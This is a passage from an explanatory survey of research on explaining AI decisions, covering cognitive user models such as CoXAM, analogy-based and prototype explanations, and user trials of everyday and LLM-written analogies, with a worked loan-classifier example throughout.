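U is the probability that the strategy gives the right answer or, when the task is to change the output, that the change succeeds. T is the expected time in seconds, and γ is how much accuracy the person would give up to save a second. A small neural network learns by trial and error to choose strategies with a high value. It first trains on other data sets, because people also bring experience to a new task.

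When CoXAM predicted an AI's wine ratings with the explanation in view, following the tree was 72.1% accurate and took 8.7 seconds on average. Going by a general impression of the weights was 75.5% accurate but took 11.2 seconds. That is 3.4 percentage points more accurate but 2.5 seconds slower, so on these averages the tree is the better choice for anyone willing to give up more than about 1.4 points of accuracy to save a second. When both formats were available, CoXAM used the tree more often.

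To compare CoXAM with people, the researchers recruited 340 participants online. Each predicted an AI's output 40 times and then tried to change it 40 times, with the explanation visible on some trials and hidden on others. The AI was a small neural network that classified either wines or mushrooms from six measurements. Participants received explanations in the form of weights, rules or a mixture of the two.

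With the explanation visible, people correctly predicted 78.7% of the AI's mushroom verdicts from rules and 65.6% from weights. With the explanation hidden, accuracy with rules fell to 63.9% for both wines and mushrooms, while accuracy with weights stayed about the same. As a result, people predicted wine verdicts from memory more accurately with weights, getting 72.3% correct. People with weights also succeeded more often at changing the AI's verdict on a wine, doing so 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for people with rules. For mushrooms, the two formats did not differ significantly on this task.

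Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules suited the mushrooms because the measurements affected the verdict less linearly, while the wine AI came closer to adding up separate effects. The mushroom trees were also slightly smaller, which could be another reason, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two. For the loan classifier, which only adds and subtracts, weights seem better, especially if applicants will have to remember them. A lender with a more irregular classifier might do better with a tree that applicants can keep in front of them.

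Even with the better format, people failed to change the AI's verdict more than half the time. One reason is that the explanations only approximated the AI, and people were told to change an input as little as possible. In CoXAM's mushroom simulations, calculating backwards produced a change that should have worked according to the weights 69.5% of the time, but it changed the AI's verdict only 48.9% of the time. An applicant who follows an unsound explanation exactly could fail in the same way.

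### How closely the model fits people

CoXAM closely reproduced people's average accuracy across the 12 combinations of data set, format and visibility when they predicted the output, with a correlation of .91 and a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. It was less accurate when people tried to change the output, with a correlation of .72 and a typical error of 5.5 points. However, the researchers had fitted the model to each participant's answers before comparing it with the group. The figures therefore show that CoXAM can describe people who have already taken part, but not that it can predict how new people will respond to a new explanation. Yang and colleagues came closer to real prediction by leaving out each photograph in turn, although they still needed drawings of it.

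CoXAM generally fitted individual answers better than simpler statistical models. For people who used rules for mushrooms, however, a plain decision tree with an allowance for random slips did better on a measure that penalises models with more adjustable parameters. The same team had a similar problem in a study of feature attribution. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) modelled 335 people, and two simple machine learning models outperformed its own model on that measure when the scores showed whether an input counted for or against the output. A model that always guessed was the best fit for 14.2% of participants.

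These models may be more useful for helping a designer understand users' mistakes. In the interviews for *CoAX*, everyone who saw scores with a direction roughly added them up. When the scores showed only how important each input was, people used three different strategies. Some ignored the inputs' values and looked for patterns in the importance scores. For example, a loan applicant might conclude that the lender rejects anyone whose debt has a higher importance score than their income. A designer could prevent this mistake by adding a plus or minus sign to each score.

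### Narrow tasks and average people

In all these experiments, people had to work out an output that the researchers had hidden. Real users normally see the output and want to know whether to trust it. The systems were also simple by current standards, with two possible labels and at most six inputs in the tables. Other researchers are trying to simulate more of what users do. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines a language model with separate modules for perception, memory and intentions to imitate people using desktop software.

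Another problem with Yang, Folke and Shafto's theory is that it treats a group as if it were one person. A prior of 80% for "barn" could mean that everyone is 80% sure, or that four people in five are certain of "barn" and the rest are certain of "flagpole". The formula gives the same prediction for both groups, but the map would persuade only the first, because under Bayes' rule people who are certain never change their minds.

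The researchers also averaged the drawings, and they excluded people whose drawings differed too much from the rest. This removed 95 of the 160 people who drew maps for the true label. Some of them were probably careless, but others may have had an unusual idea of what matters in a picture, and an average explanation is most likely to confuse those users. *Rules or Weights?* similarly left out 300 people who failed its comprehension questions, so CoXAM may underestimate how often people misread these explanations.

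The amount of data the theory needs also limits its use to designers. Predicting the answers of 46 people required drawings from 137. Testing the explanations directly would have been easier, unless the same drawings could be reused for many different saliency methods.

### Choosing explanations that persuade

A model of the user can tell a designer which explanation will lead people to the truth, but it can just as easily identify the one that will lead them wherever the designer wants. The method in the 2021 study by Yang and colleagues makes this easy to see. It simulates a learner and favours the examples most likely to bring that learner to a chosen conclusion:

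probability of choosing the examples ∝ probability that the learner reaches the conclusion after seeing them

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The researchers set the conclusion to the classifier's actual output, so the method helped people predict that output. The calculation would have worked the same way with a different conclusion. They also used the calculation to rank examples from helpful to misleading.

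The temptation to choose the most convincing explanation is greatest when users can already see the output. Suppose a hospital's AI has spotted a tumour in a scan, and several saliency methods give different maps of the regions it used. According to Yang, Folke and Shafto's theory, doctors will be most convinced by the map closest to the one they would have drawn themselves. If a supplier always shows that map, the AI will seem to reason like a doctor even when it reacted to a label in the corner of the scan, and doctors will trust it most in the cases where they should be suspicious.

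Rawshan and colleagues warn that developers who optimise explanations for the tasks in CoXAM may neglect whatever those tasks leave out. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. They want developers to use CoXAM to find and correct faulty reasoning, and to test the results on real users.

If the program scores explanations only by how the user responds, the developer's good intentions are a weak safeguard against misleading ones. A stronger safeguard would be to check each explanation against the AI first, for example by covering the highlighted region to see whether the output changes, and to let the user model choose only among explanations that pass. The developer should also test the chosen explanations on cases where the AI is wrong. If they make people more likely to accept its mistakes, the user model has selected explanations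 for their persuasiveness.

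## Explaining one case by comparing it with another case

The exam used earlier to explain the loan classifier came from outside the lender's business. A lender can also take both base and target from its own records and explain one decision by comparing it with others. The simplest way is to show the applicant a similar case: "We also refused someone with an income of 42 and a debt of 32." This only works if the applicant accepts that similar people get similar results.

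The lender could instead show a parallel change. It picks two past applicants who differed in one respect and got different results, then points out that the new applicant differs in the same way from someone it approved. As in structural alignment, the relation within each pair has to match, but the two pairs need not look alike.

### A is to B as C is to D

Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, proposed explanations of this second kind. They rest on the analogical proportion "A is to B as C is to D", often written A : B :: C : D. Suppose the lender has to explain its refusal to D:

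| Applicant | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 30 | Approved |
| B | 40 | 30 | 25 | Refused |
| C | 60 | 60 | 30 | Approved |
| D | 60 | 70 | 25 | Refused |

It could write: "You differ from C in the same way that B differs from A. In both cases, 10,000 more in debt turned an approval into a refusal."

To measure how good an analogy is, Hüllermeier rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and calculates for each one:

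v = 1 − |(a − b) − (c − d)| if a − b and c − d have the same sign, and v = 0 otherwise

The strength of the analogy is the average score over all features. If incomes and debts run from 0 to 100 thousand, the income differences here are both 0 and the debt differences are both −0.1, so both features score 1 and the analogy is perfect. If D had a debt of 75, debt would score 0.95 and the average would be 0.975. A small change can also lower the average sharply. With D's original debt, if B earned 41 instead of 40, one pair would differ slightly in income and the other not at all, so income would score 0 and the average would drop to 0.5.

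To justify a prediction about a new case D, a program searches for three past cases, A, B and C, that form a strong analogy with it, so that A is to B as C is to D. It then applies the change in outcome between A and B to C and D. If A was approved, B was refused and C was approved, then D should be refused. This is a candidate inference like any other. The program can also take a majority vote among the predictions from several analogies. The method works even for a system that reaches its decisions in a different way, but the analogy then doesn't explain how the system reached them.

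C is the case most similar to D, yet C got the loan. From C alone, D could learn that a debt of 60 would have been low enough, but could still believe that the lender has a debt limit somewhere above 60. The other pair rules this out, because the lender refused B with a debt of 30. It also rules out a limit on the ratio of debt to income, since the lender refused B at 75% and approved C at 100%. Four cases are enough to refute both mistakes that the lender's other explanations seemed likely to cause.

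Hüllermeier uses the example of 172 mathematics journals, graded from A* to C and described by five measures such as citations per year. The manager of a B journal may not be persuaded by a similar journal that also got a B, because hers is slightly better on most measures. She might accept the grade if she were shown an A journal and a B journal that differ by 100 articles a year, and hers differed from another A journal by the same amount. An analogy with two B journals that differ just as much can also show that a difference is too small to matter.

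The three other journals can come from anywhere in the data, so a journal in this set has nearly five million possible ordered triples, compared with 171 possible neighbours. Hüllermeier counts this larger choice as an advantage, but with so many triples available, one could probably also find a plausible analogy for a bad decision. Hüllermeier leaves open which analogy best explains a given prediction, describes the paper's evidence as anecdotal, and calls for a study with experts.

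### When the same change has a different effect

*Some recent advances in reasoning based on analogical proportions* (Bounhas, Prade and Richard, 2022) explains what the second pair adds by sorting the features into those that all four cases share, those that differ between the pairs (the context) and those that change within each pair. In the loan example, income is the context and debt is the change. One contrasting case shows that a change mattered in one context, and a second pair suggests a rule by showing that the same change mattered in another.

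The rule may have exceptions. Someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 20 scores 50, and with a debt of 30 still scores 45. If these two cases replace C and D, the analogy is still perfect, but it predicts a refusal when the lender would approve both. Bounhas and colleagues cite a proof that, for yes-or-no features, such inferences are always right only if the outcome is an "affine" function of the features. In such a function, changing a given feature either always changes the outcome or never does. The loan classifier doesn't behave this way, because an extra 10 thousand of debt turns an approval into a refusal only for applicants with fewer than 5 points to spare.

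To remedy this, they propose counting how often the same change altered the result and how often it did not, then looking for a property that separates the two groups. Here that property is the margin above 30, which an applicant cannot see from income or debt alone.

Even without an exception, several rules can fit the same few cases. All four applicants in the table fit this incorrect rule: "The debt limit is 25 for incomes below 50 and 65 for everyone else." Someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 60 who relied on it would expect approval but score only 20. High earners with debts above 65 would expect rejection, though the lender would approve many of them. Another pair at an income of 50 would show that the rule is wrong. A lender that uses twenty features would need a great many pairs, and few applicants would read them.

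### Pairs that a model finds equally alike

Some models calculate how alike two things are, for example to find patients similar to the one a doctor is treating. *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022) explains such a result by showing other pairs that the model rates as about equally alike. In one example, two sentences described damage by foreign logging and fishing companies, but only one of them also mentioned a "dolphin scheme". The model put the distance between them at 0.19, where 0 means identical. The analogous pair, at 0.21, consisted of two sentences about Singapore's trade with the United States, one of which added that Singapore is a small city-state. The reader is supposed to notice that some extra context makes only a small difference to the model's result.

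The method looks for the pairs that make this total as small as possible:

total = Σ (distance within the analogous pair − distance within the original pair)² + λ₁ × Σ (1 − cos θ) − λ₂ × Σ (squared distance between analogous pairs)

The first sum favours pairs to which the model gives the same similarity score as it gives the original pair. For the second, a program represents every sentence as a point and draws an arrow from one member of each pair to the other. θ is the angle between a pair's arrow and the original pair's, so parallel arrows add nothing. The last sum favours variety. If the model gives two patients a high similarity score because of their illnesses, the analogies should include pairs of rich and poor patients, so that nobody attributes the similarity to income. The positive numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and last sums.

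The results are uneven. In one example, the sentences "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard" had a distance of 0.38. The best analogy replaced the harp with hackysack, a game, and had a distance of 0.40. The next two analogies had distances of 0.19 and 0.59, and one of them was about the selection of cricket players.

In the user study, 41 people, most with backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics, predicted whether the model would classify two sentences as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. They did significantly better with analogies than with three simpler explanations, one of which used only the parallel arrows. They also did slightly better with analogies than with a feature attribution that took account of how words interact, such as "harp" being swapped for "keyboard", but that difference was not significant.

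This is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because participants could have copied the answer. The method chooses pairs to which the model gives nearly the same distance as the original pair, and participants saw those distances. One participant liked having several examples because "some questions have all three examples in the same class". The attribution also came with an estimate of the answer, so the comparison between the two methods was reasonably fair. Ramamurthy and colleagues report further evidence that people also used their own judgement.

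### Training examples as evidence

A model can also be designed to make its decisions by comparison. In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) built one that detects propaganda in news sentences. It turns each sentence into a point and learns 20 other points, called prototypes, that lie near clusters of training sentences. Its decision depends only on how far a new sentence is from each prototype. People can't read a prototype, so the explanation shows the training sentence nearest to each of the five prototypes that most influenced the decision.

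The researchers collected 540 responses on 20 sentences, half of which the model had misclassified, and warned participants that it was wrong half the time. People judged the model's decision correctly 50% of the time with these examples and 43.3% with random ones. Guessing would have given 40%, because one of the five possible answers was "I have no idea".

The whole advantage comes from how often people chose that answer instead of making a prediction. They chose it 8% of the time with the model's examples and 23.3% of the time with random ones. Of the predictions they made, about 54% were right with the model's examples and 56% with random ones. The model's examples apparently made people more willing to predict but no more accurate.

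The examples also drew people towards the model's verdict. Without help, participants recognised propaganda 59% of the time. On sentences the model got wrong, this fell to 38% with the examples and 26% with both the examples and the verdict. When the model was right, seeing both raised it to 84%.

A follow-up, *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023), reported much higher figures. Workers reproduced 90% of the model's decisions on text sentiment and 92% on a question-answering task, against 42% and 49% with random examples. But the models were right at least about 95% of the time, so anyone who read the texts carefully would have matched them without knowing how they worked. Workers did nearly as well with the feature attribution method LIME, at 87% and 90%.

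### Trials from 2025 and 2026

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest recent test with professionals. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with prototype explanations that compared parts of the image with images from the training data. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates, and to 14.3 when the explanations were added. The second improvement was not statistically significant, and practice could explain it because everyone took the stages in the same order. Some clinicians did worse with the explanations, and nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit. Confidence rose slightly, but appropriate reliance did not change significantly. According to the survey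 *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), this is still the only such study with clinicians in medical imaging.

Several studies suggest that examples are better at making people agree with an AI than at helping them catch its errors. In *EPIC* (2025), people who saw prototypes recognised an image classifier's correct predictions but had trouble spotting its mistakes. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes an earlier stock-trading experiment in which people followed a confident but mistaken AI more often when shown examples than when shown attributions or rules. In Cau and Spano's own trial, 288 people decided on loan applications with different kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, although participants found them harder to understand.

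*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an exception. In its study of two groups of 25 people, prototypes helped participants anticipate the failures of a program that drives in a racing game, without making them more confident.

The most promising design shows how much each difference between two cases changes the estimate. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) borrows this method from estate agents, who value a house by adjusting the prices of similar ones. One example starts from a house that sold for $600,000. The house being valued has a smaller living area, which subtracts $76,800. It is also in better condition, which adds $2,800, and a twentieth of a mile closer to the centre, which adds $44,800. The last adjustment looks odd for such a short distance, and a list of similar houses would not have shown it.

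In an online trial, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries. Those who saw the step-by-step adjustments made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than those who saw the cases alone. Adjustments that assumed a straight-line relationship did not significantly help. Accuracy improved with up to two or three cases and got worse with a fourth. In earlier interviews, some people had relied on only the closest one or two cases. The trial does not establish that participants understood the model better, because they were estimating real prices, not the model's output, and the screen showed them a combined estimate that they could adopt.

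For D, the same approach would give this explanation: "C scored 30, the minimum we need. You have 10 thousand more debt, which takes off 5 points." This includes how much the extra debt lowers the score, which D would otherwise have to work out from the four cases.

### When people see a different likeness

Showing someone a similar case does not tell them which features make it similar. In *EUCA* (2021), people who saw similar cases compared them and made up a decision process for the AI. One participant, reading about a person with diabetes who "sounds a lot like me", began to feel that the prediction might be accurate. If a lender refuses a nurse a loan and shows her the case of another nurse it refused, she may conclude that it distrusts nurses, even though occupation is not an input to its classifier. The propaganda detector's examples had the same weakness. It matched a sentence about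 a "feeding frenzy" over a senator with one that called an investigation a "witch hunt". Nothing was highlighted, so participants could easily have thought the connection was American politics.

A lender can avoid this by listing only income and debt, side by side. Photographs have no such list, and what a network treats as similar may look different to a person. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, had people tell butterflies from moths using one example of each. When the classifier picked the examples closest by its own measure, people did 17 percentage points worse than with random examples. The researchers then trained a network both to classify the pictures and to match people's judgments of which ones look alike. With its examples, people did 17.8 points better than with random ones.

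It would have been easier to leave the classifier alone and let a separate program choose examples that look right to people. Liu and colleagues call this persuasion because the examples would have no connection with the prediction they appear to justify. Training one network for both purposes reduces the risk, but a convincing example may still have had little influence on the result. For models that use prototypes, *Deep Prototype Learning* recommends removing the prototype to see whether the prediction changes.

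## Explaining a model by comparison with everyday things

Cases from a system's own records help only people who understand what the records describe. If an AI system diagnoses prostate cancer because of "cribriform and fused glands", a second sample with the same glands won't make the reason clearer to the patient. In *It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2022) proposed comparing such a reason with something everyone knows. For example, the glands indicate cancer much as a horn on the head indicates a unicorn. The researchers argued that laypeople can act on an explanation without understanding it technically. Airline passengers decide whether to fly without studying lift and drag, and a patient may only need to know how strongly the glands point to cancer.

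### Filling in the blanks

A system that explains every decision in this way needs a large stock of analogies. The Delft team collected 600 of them from 100 people online. Half of these people worked with photographs of food, which counted as high-calorie if it was more than 30% fat, and the other half with photographs of rooms. Each task marked certain objects in a photograph, such as chocolate and ice cream. The participant chose a sentence for how strongly the objects supported the label, and filled in its blanks with an everyday comparison. There were six templates:

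| Strength of evidence | Example about food | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Definite sign | Mayonnaise and high-calorie food | A trunk and an elephant |
| Typical association | Chocolate and high-calorie food | Printers and offices, though some homes have printers too |
| Insufficient | Bread, which both kinds of food may contain | A chair, which could be in a living room or a bedroom |
| Irrelevant | A plate | A stone, if you want to know which continent you are on |
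| Seldom found | Carrots in high-calorie food | Cats in water |
| Contradiction | A vegetable salad and high-calorie food | Water and electrical appliances |

Five experts from the researchers' own department then rated 294 of the analogies on nine dimensions. Three were yes-or-no questions about grammar, truth and ambiguity, and the other six used a scale from 1 to 5. The experts judged a comparison true as written in 198 of 358 valid ratings and true with its two terms swapped in another 49. In nearly a third of the ratings, they judged it true in neither order. The averages and correlations below cover only the analogies the experts considered true. An agreement score of 0 means the experts agreed no more than by chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly.

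| Dimension | Average | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of the everyday things | 4.19 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Simplicity | 4.11 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Transferability to other contexts | 3.52 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Helpfulness | 3.23 | – | 0.14 |
| Relational similarity | 3.01 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Structural correspondence | 2.66 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The experts barely agreed on the qualities that matter to a reader, such as helpfulness. One participant compared "Lemon is seldom found in high calorie food" with the fact that having hair is irrelevant for recognising a human. Two experts gave this analogy the top mark for helpfulness, two the lowest, and one a 2. The correlations are all statistically significant, but each comes from ratings by the same person, who may simply have liked some analogies more than others.

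Relational similarity and structural correspondence come from theories of analogy, including Gentner's. They measure how well the two sides of an analogy match, but no dimension measures whether the reader can infer anything new from the match. Transferability may even work against such inference, because readers can't learn much about a particular explanation from an analogy that fits almost any explanation.

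### A trial with photographs of skin

In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) tested the analogies on a task most laypeople find hard. They asked 280 people whether each of 14 photographs showed a benign or malignant skin lesion. People first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. The system classified 10 of the 14 photographs correctly.

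The model scored each lesion on eight medical concepts, such as streaks or a blue-whitish veil, multiplied each score by a weight and added up the results. The researchers replaced names like "irregular streaks" with "type 1" and "type 2" so that the names wouldn't reveal which concepts were bad signs.

One group saw only the verdict. A second also saw a label for each important concept, such as "absence of Streaks - type 1: strong evidence". A third read a plain sentence saying that type 1 streaks are definitely a sign of malignancy, so their absence supports the verdict "benign". A fourth read the same sentence followed by "This is like how a beak is a definite sign of a bird." The fifth group could click a button to see the analogy.

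| | Verdict only | Labels | Plain sentences | Sentences and analogies | Analogies on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55 | 55 | 55 | 53 | 62 |
| Concept-learning score | – | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Final accuracy | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong answer | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

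For the concept-learning score, people picked the concepts that pointed to each diagnosis. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing choices. The groups did not differ significantly, and none had learned much, given that someone who tossed a coin for each of the eight concepts would average about 0.49.

Final accuracy did not differ significantly either. Every group would have done better by always accepting the system's verdict, which was right 71% of the time. Averaged over all five groups, seeing the verdict raised accuracy from 56% to 80% on the ten photographs where the system was right, and lowered it from 40% to 22% on the four where it was wrong.

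People who read the plain sentences switched to correct advice in 70% of the cases where they had started with a wrong answer, significantly more often than people who got the verdict alone, the labels or the analogies. The analogy group had also read the plain sentences, so adding the analogies seems to have cancelled the benefit.

It is less clear that the plain sentences improved understanding. They replaced "strong evidence" with "definitely a sign", which may have persuaded people by sounding more certain. People who read them also gave up about two-thirds of their correct answers when the system wrongly disagreed. He and colleagues regard this as over-reliance, although the groups did not differ significantly on this measure.

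In the two analogy groups, 39.1% of people found the analogies helpful. Only 24.5% of those who saw them automatically did, compared with 51.6% of those who could ask for them. Offering analogies on request looks like the better design, but people in that group took the longest, about 11 minutes for the 14 photographs compared with under 10 for those who saw analogies automatically. People who found the analogies helpful trusted the system more but did not rely on it more appropriately.

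People most often complained that they couldn't connect the everyday comparison with the medical one. Another person understood the connection but saw no point in it: "It was essentially saying water is wet".

### What a beak leaves out

Structure-mapping theory gives a reason for that complaint. The plain sentence has already told readers that streaks are a sign of malignancy before they reach the comparison with a beak as a sign of a bird. The two relations match, but the comparison contains no other relation that readers could apply to streaks. In the comparison of heat with water, readers could carry over a cause that was missing from the description of heat.

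Readers who do take something more from the analogy are likely to go wrong. The system treats missing type 1 streaks as one consideration among several, and the other concepts can outweigh it. But every bird has a beak, so an animal without one can't be a bird, and these readers may conclude by the same reasoning that a lesion without type 1 streaks can't be malignant. That would be a dangerous mistake for a patient to make.

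The researchers also paired concepts with comparisons more or less arbitrarily. They hand-picked 37 analogies from those that experts had judged true, grammatical and simple. These covered four of the six templates: definite sign, typical association, seldom found and contradiction. A program then picked one at random from the template that matched the strength of the evidence. Streaks were therefore compared with a beak only because each is a strong sign of something. Each photograph came with four to seven such explanations, so those for a single photograph of a patient's skin could mention a bird, some fish and several other unrelated things, and none of them showed how the system combines its evidence.

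The theory explains the lack of benefit better than it explains the harm. He and his colleagues suggest that people who found a comparison implausible took this as a sign that the advice was wrong too. The trial also didn't include a richer analogy, so it can't show whether one would have worked. The trial is strong evidence only against adding a comparison to a sentence that people can already understand.

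### As reliable as a French train

An earlier Delft study used analogies to explain how often a system is right. There was some reason to expect this to work, because analogies had helped communicate medical risks. In one experiment, people who were bad with numbers could tell different levels of risk apart only after seeing them compared with smoking a certain number of cigarettes a day. A comparison with drawing a red ball from a jar, which is less familiar, had not helped people distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from 1 in 900.

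In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), 281 people decided on ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read this too, along with a statement that the system was about as reliable as the five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

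Neither the percentage nor the analogies significantly changed how often people agreed with the system or switched to its advice. People shown analogies made the right decision 48% of the time, significantly less often than those shown only the advice (54%) or the percentage (55%).

Some participants' views about the everyday thing interfered with the comparison. One considered French trains highly efficient and so distrusted the comparison. Another did not believe weather forecasts and "thought the same of the system". Others did not need a comparison because they understood the percentage without one.

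To find out whether the choice of base mattered, the researchers gave another 248 people all three comparisons, with four applications for each. Participants rated their familiarity with the weather forecast at 5.1 out of 6 and with French trains at 1.7, but relied on the system about equally with both. Because everyone saw analogies, the researchers could not check whether analogies really make decisions worse.

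He and colleagues suspect that people overrated their own skill. Participants in the first study were right only 52% of the time on average and would have done better by following the system more often. But someone who expects to be right nine times out of ten has no reason to defer to a system that is right three times out of four, however vividly a designer explains that figure. The researchers cite an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people relied on a system more after seeing its score next to their own.

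This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody asked the participants how well they thought they were doing. If the analogies made people trust their own judgement too much, they should also have followed the advice less often, but there was no significant decrease. The stated accuracy may also have been too low to have an effect. Yin and colleagues had found that stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference to reliance, while stating 90% or 95% made a small difference.

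### Weighing income against debt

Both Delft studies used analogies to explain a single fact, either how strong a piece of evidence was or how accurate a system was. Analogies are more useful when several things depend on one another, as in the loan classifier, which approves an application if income minus half the debt is at least 30.

The lender's decision works like a pair of scales. The applicant's income goes in the left pan, and half the debt plus a fixed weight of 30 goes in the right. The lender approves the loan if the left pan is at least as heavy as the right.

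For the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30, the scales hold 40 on the left and 15 + 30 = 45 on the right, so the lender refuses. Anyone who has used scales can see that the applicant could fix this by adding 5 to the left or by paying back 10 of the debt, which takes 5 off the right. They can also see that a large debt is no obstacle if the income is large enough. These candidate inferences are all true. The one-line rule implies them too, but a reader has to do some algebra to derive them.

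However, a kilogram weighs the same in either pan of the scales, so people may remember that the lender weighs income against debt but forget that debt counts half. This applicant would then compare 40 with 30 + 30 = 60 and believe they were 20 short instead of 5. A seesaw could show the difference if the debt sat half as far from the middle as the income and the fixed weight. But it would help only people who know exactly how distance makes up for weight, and the students who reasoned badly about water show how risky it is to assume such knowledge. The exam that takes off half a mark for a wrong answer explains the half better, but it makes debt look like a mistake.

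Scales also tip further when the difference is larger. An applicant might conclude that a larger difference leads to a bigger loan or a lower interest rate, although the classifier only outputs yes or no.

A lender could test whether the scales help by giving some people the rule alone and others the rule with the scales, then asking both groups to predict the classifier's decisions on new applicants. Someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 50 would make a good test case. The classifier approves this person, since 60 is more than 25 + 30, but people who count the whole debt would predict a refusal.

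### Analogies for teaching how AI works

Teachers often use analogies with this kind of connected structure. *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics* (Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which analogies improved students' understanding and problem-solving but also led to unintended inferences. For example, students who compare an atom with the solar system may conclude that electrons attract one another as planets do. Students tend to learn more from analogies they have made themselves, perhaps because they know which parts are supposed to match, but they seldom make them unprompted. When Sirnoorkar and colleagues asked physics students to explain an energy curve to a second grader, few used an analogy, unlike the AI systems the students consulted afterwards. The same students produced a variety of analogies when the researchers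 asked for an explanation in everyday terms.

Two small studies have tested AI-written analogies on people learning about AI itself. In *LLM-Generated Personalized Analogies to Foster AI Literacy in Adult Novices* (2024), Cao, Chen and colleagues taught 60 adults about linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, and convolutional neural networks, which are often used to process images. Half read analogies that GPT-4 had adapted to their interests and previous knowledge. The others read standard explanations with some general analogies.

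Both groups improved by about the same amount on a multiple-choice quiz, 2.56 points with personalised analogies and 2.64 without. But people with personalised analogies felt they had learned faster, were more confident they could explain the ideas to someone else, and enjoyed the material more.

Their confidence was partly justified. Two experts marked the participants' written explanations before and after the lesson. Understanding improved more with personalised analogies (from 1.05 to 2.81) than without them (from 0.92 to 1.99), as did applying the ideas (from 0.20 to 2.04, compared with 0.24 to 0.96). Accuracy improved slightly less with the analogies (from 1.00 to 1.87, compared with 1.02 to 2.06), so they may have given people more to write about without making what they wrote more correct. The results warrant some caution because the paper repeats the average quiz gains, with minus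 signs, as the results of its significance tests, which is probably a mistake.

Cristescu (2025), in *Conceptual Bridges in Machine Learning*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, used GPT-4o to write analogies for the parts of a simple neural network. Fifteen people with some training in machine learning rated them, and agreed about as little as the experts in the 2022 study had. Cristescu chose four for a test on 23 beginners:

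- The learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each step of training, is like the length of a hiker's stride.
- Overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones, is like memorising the answers to a practice exam.
- Hidden layers, which process the input in stages, are like relay teams in a factory.
- A bias, a constant that is added inside the network, is like the baseline setting of a thermostat.

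People who read these analogies alongside the definitions did not learn significantly more than those who read only the definitions. Everyone answered one question per topic before the lesson and one after, so the test could have missed any effect that wasn't very large. The thermostat analogy did worst. Beginners who read it improved by 0.27 of a mark on average, compared with 0.67 for those who didn't. That difference may be due to chance, but Kempton's interviews had already shown that a thermostat is a poor basis for an analogy, because many people misunderstand how one works.

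### Leaving students alone with an analogy

High-school students had similar trouble with AI-written analogies for physics and biology. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025), Shao, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write three analogies for each of ten topics. Only 16 of the 30 were correct. Adding more rules to the prompt didn't raise that number. When the model chose its best analogy for each topic, three of the five for physics were still wrong.

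The researchers then gave a test on four topics to two classes at a Chinese school. All the students had the textbook explanations, and half also had the analogies. Among the 44 who completed the test, those with analogies did significantly better on the biology questions but not on the physics ones. The physics result is not surprising, since the researchers had deliberately included an incorrect physics analogy. The analogies raised students' confidence in both subjects, and confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy.

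A correct analogy could also mislead students by leaving something out. The immune system analogy covered the cells that release antibodies but not the cells that recognise the intruder. On a question about this, students with the analogy scored 27 percentage points lower than those without it, and some of them thought the same cells did both jobs. Two students said in interviews that they read the analogy first and did not go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear. Newer models probably make fewer factual errors than GPT-4o did, but that would not change this habit.

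Automatic quality checks may not catch such omissions either. *Teaching Through Analogies* (2026), a system for generating educational analogies, includes a prompt that has a language model grade them. The top mark for coherence goes to pairs whose connection most people would see without an explanation. That criterion is reasonable, but an obvious connection can still lead people to false conclusions, and the only way to find out is to ask them what they concluded.

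In a second study, Shao and colleagues gave the analogies to two teachers, who chose and rewrote them for a week of lessons. One of them had objected in an interview to analogies that try to cover every feature of a concept. Falling dominoes are a good comparison for a nuclear chain reaction, for instance, but nothing about them corresponds to the conversion of mass into energy, so it is better to leave the conversion out of the analogy and teach it separately. The students responded well to the revised analogies, and their homework improved. The study had only two teachers and 50 students, so the improvement may have had other causes.

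A lender could treat an analogy for its classifier in the same way. It would need only one, so someone who knows the system could cut it down to the parts that work and test it on a few applicants. This is much harder if a program writes a new analogy for every decision, because the applicant is the first person to read it.

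## The comparisons users make without being told

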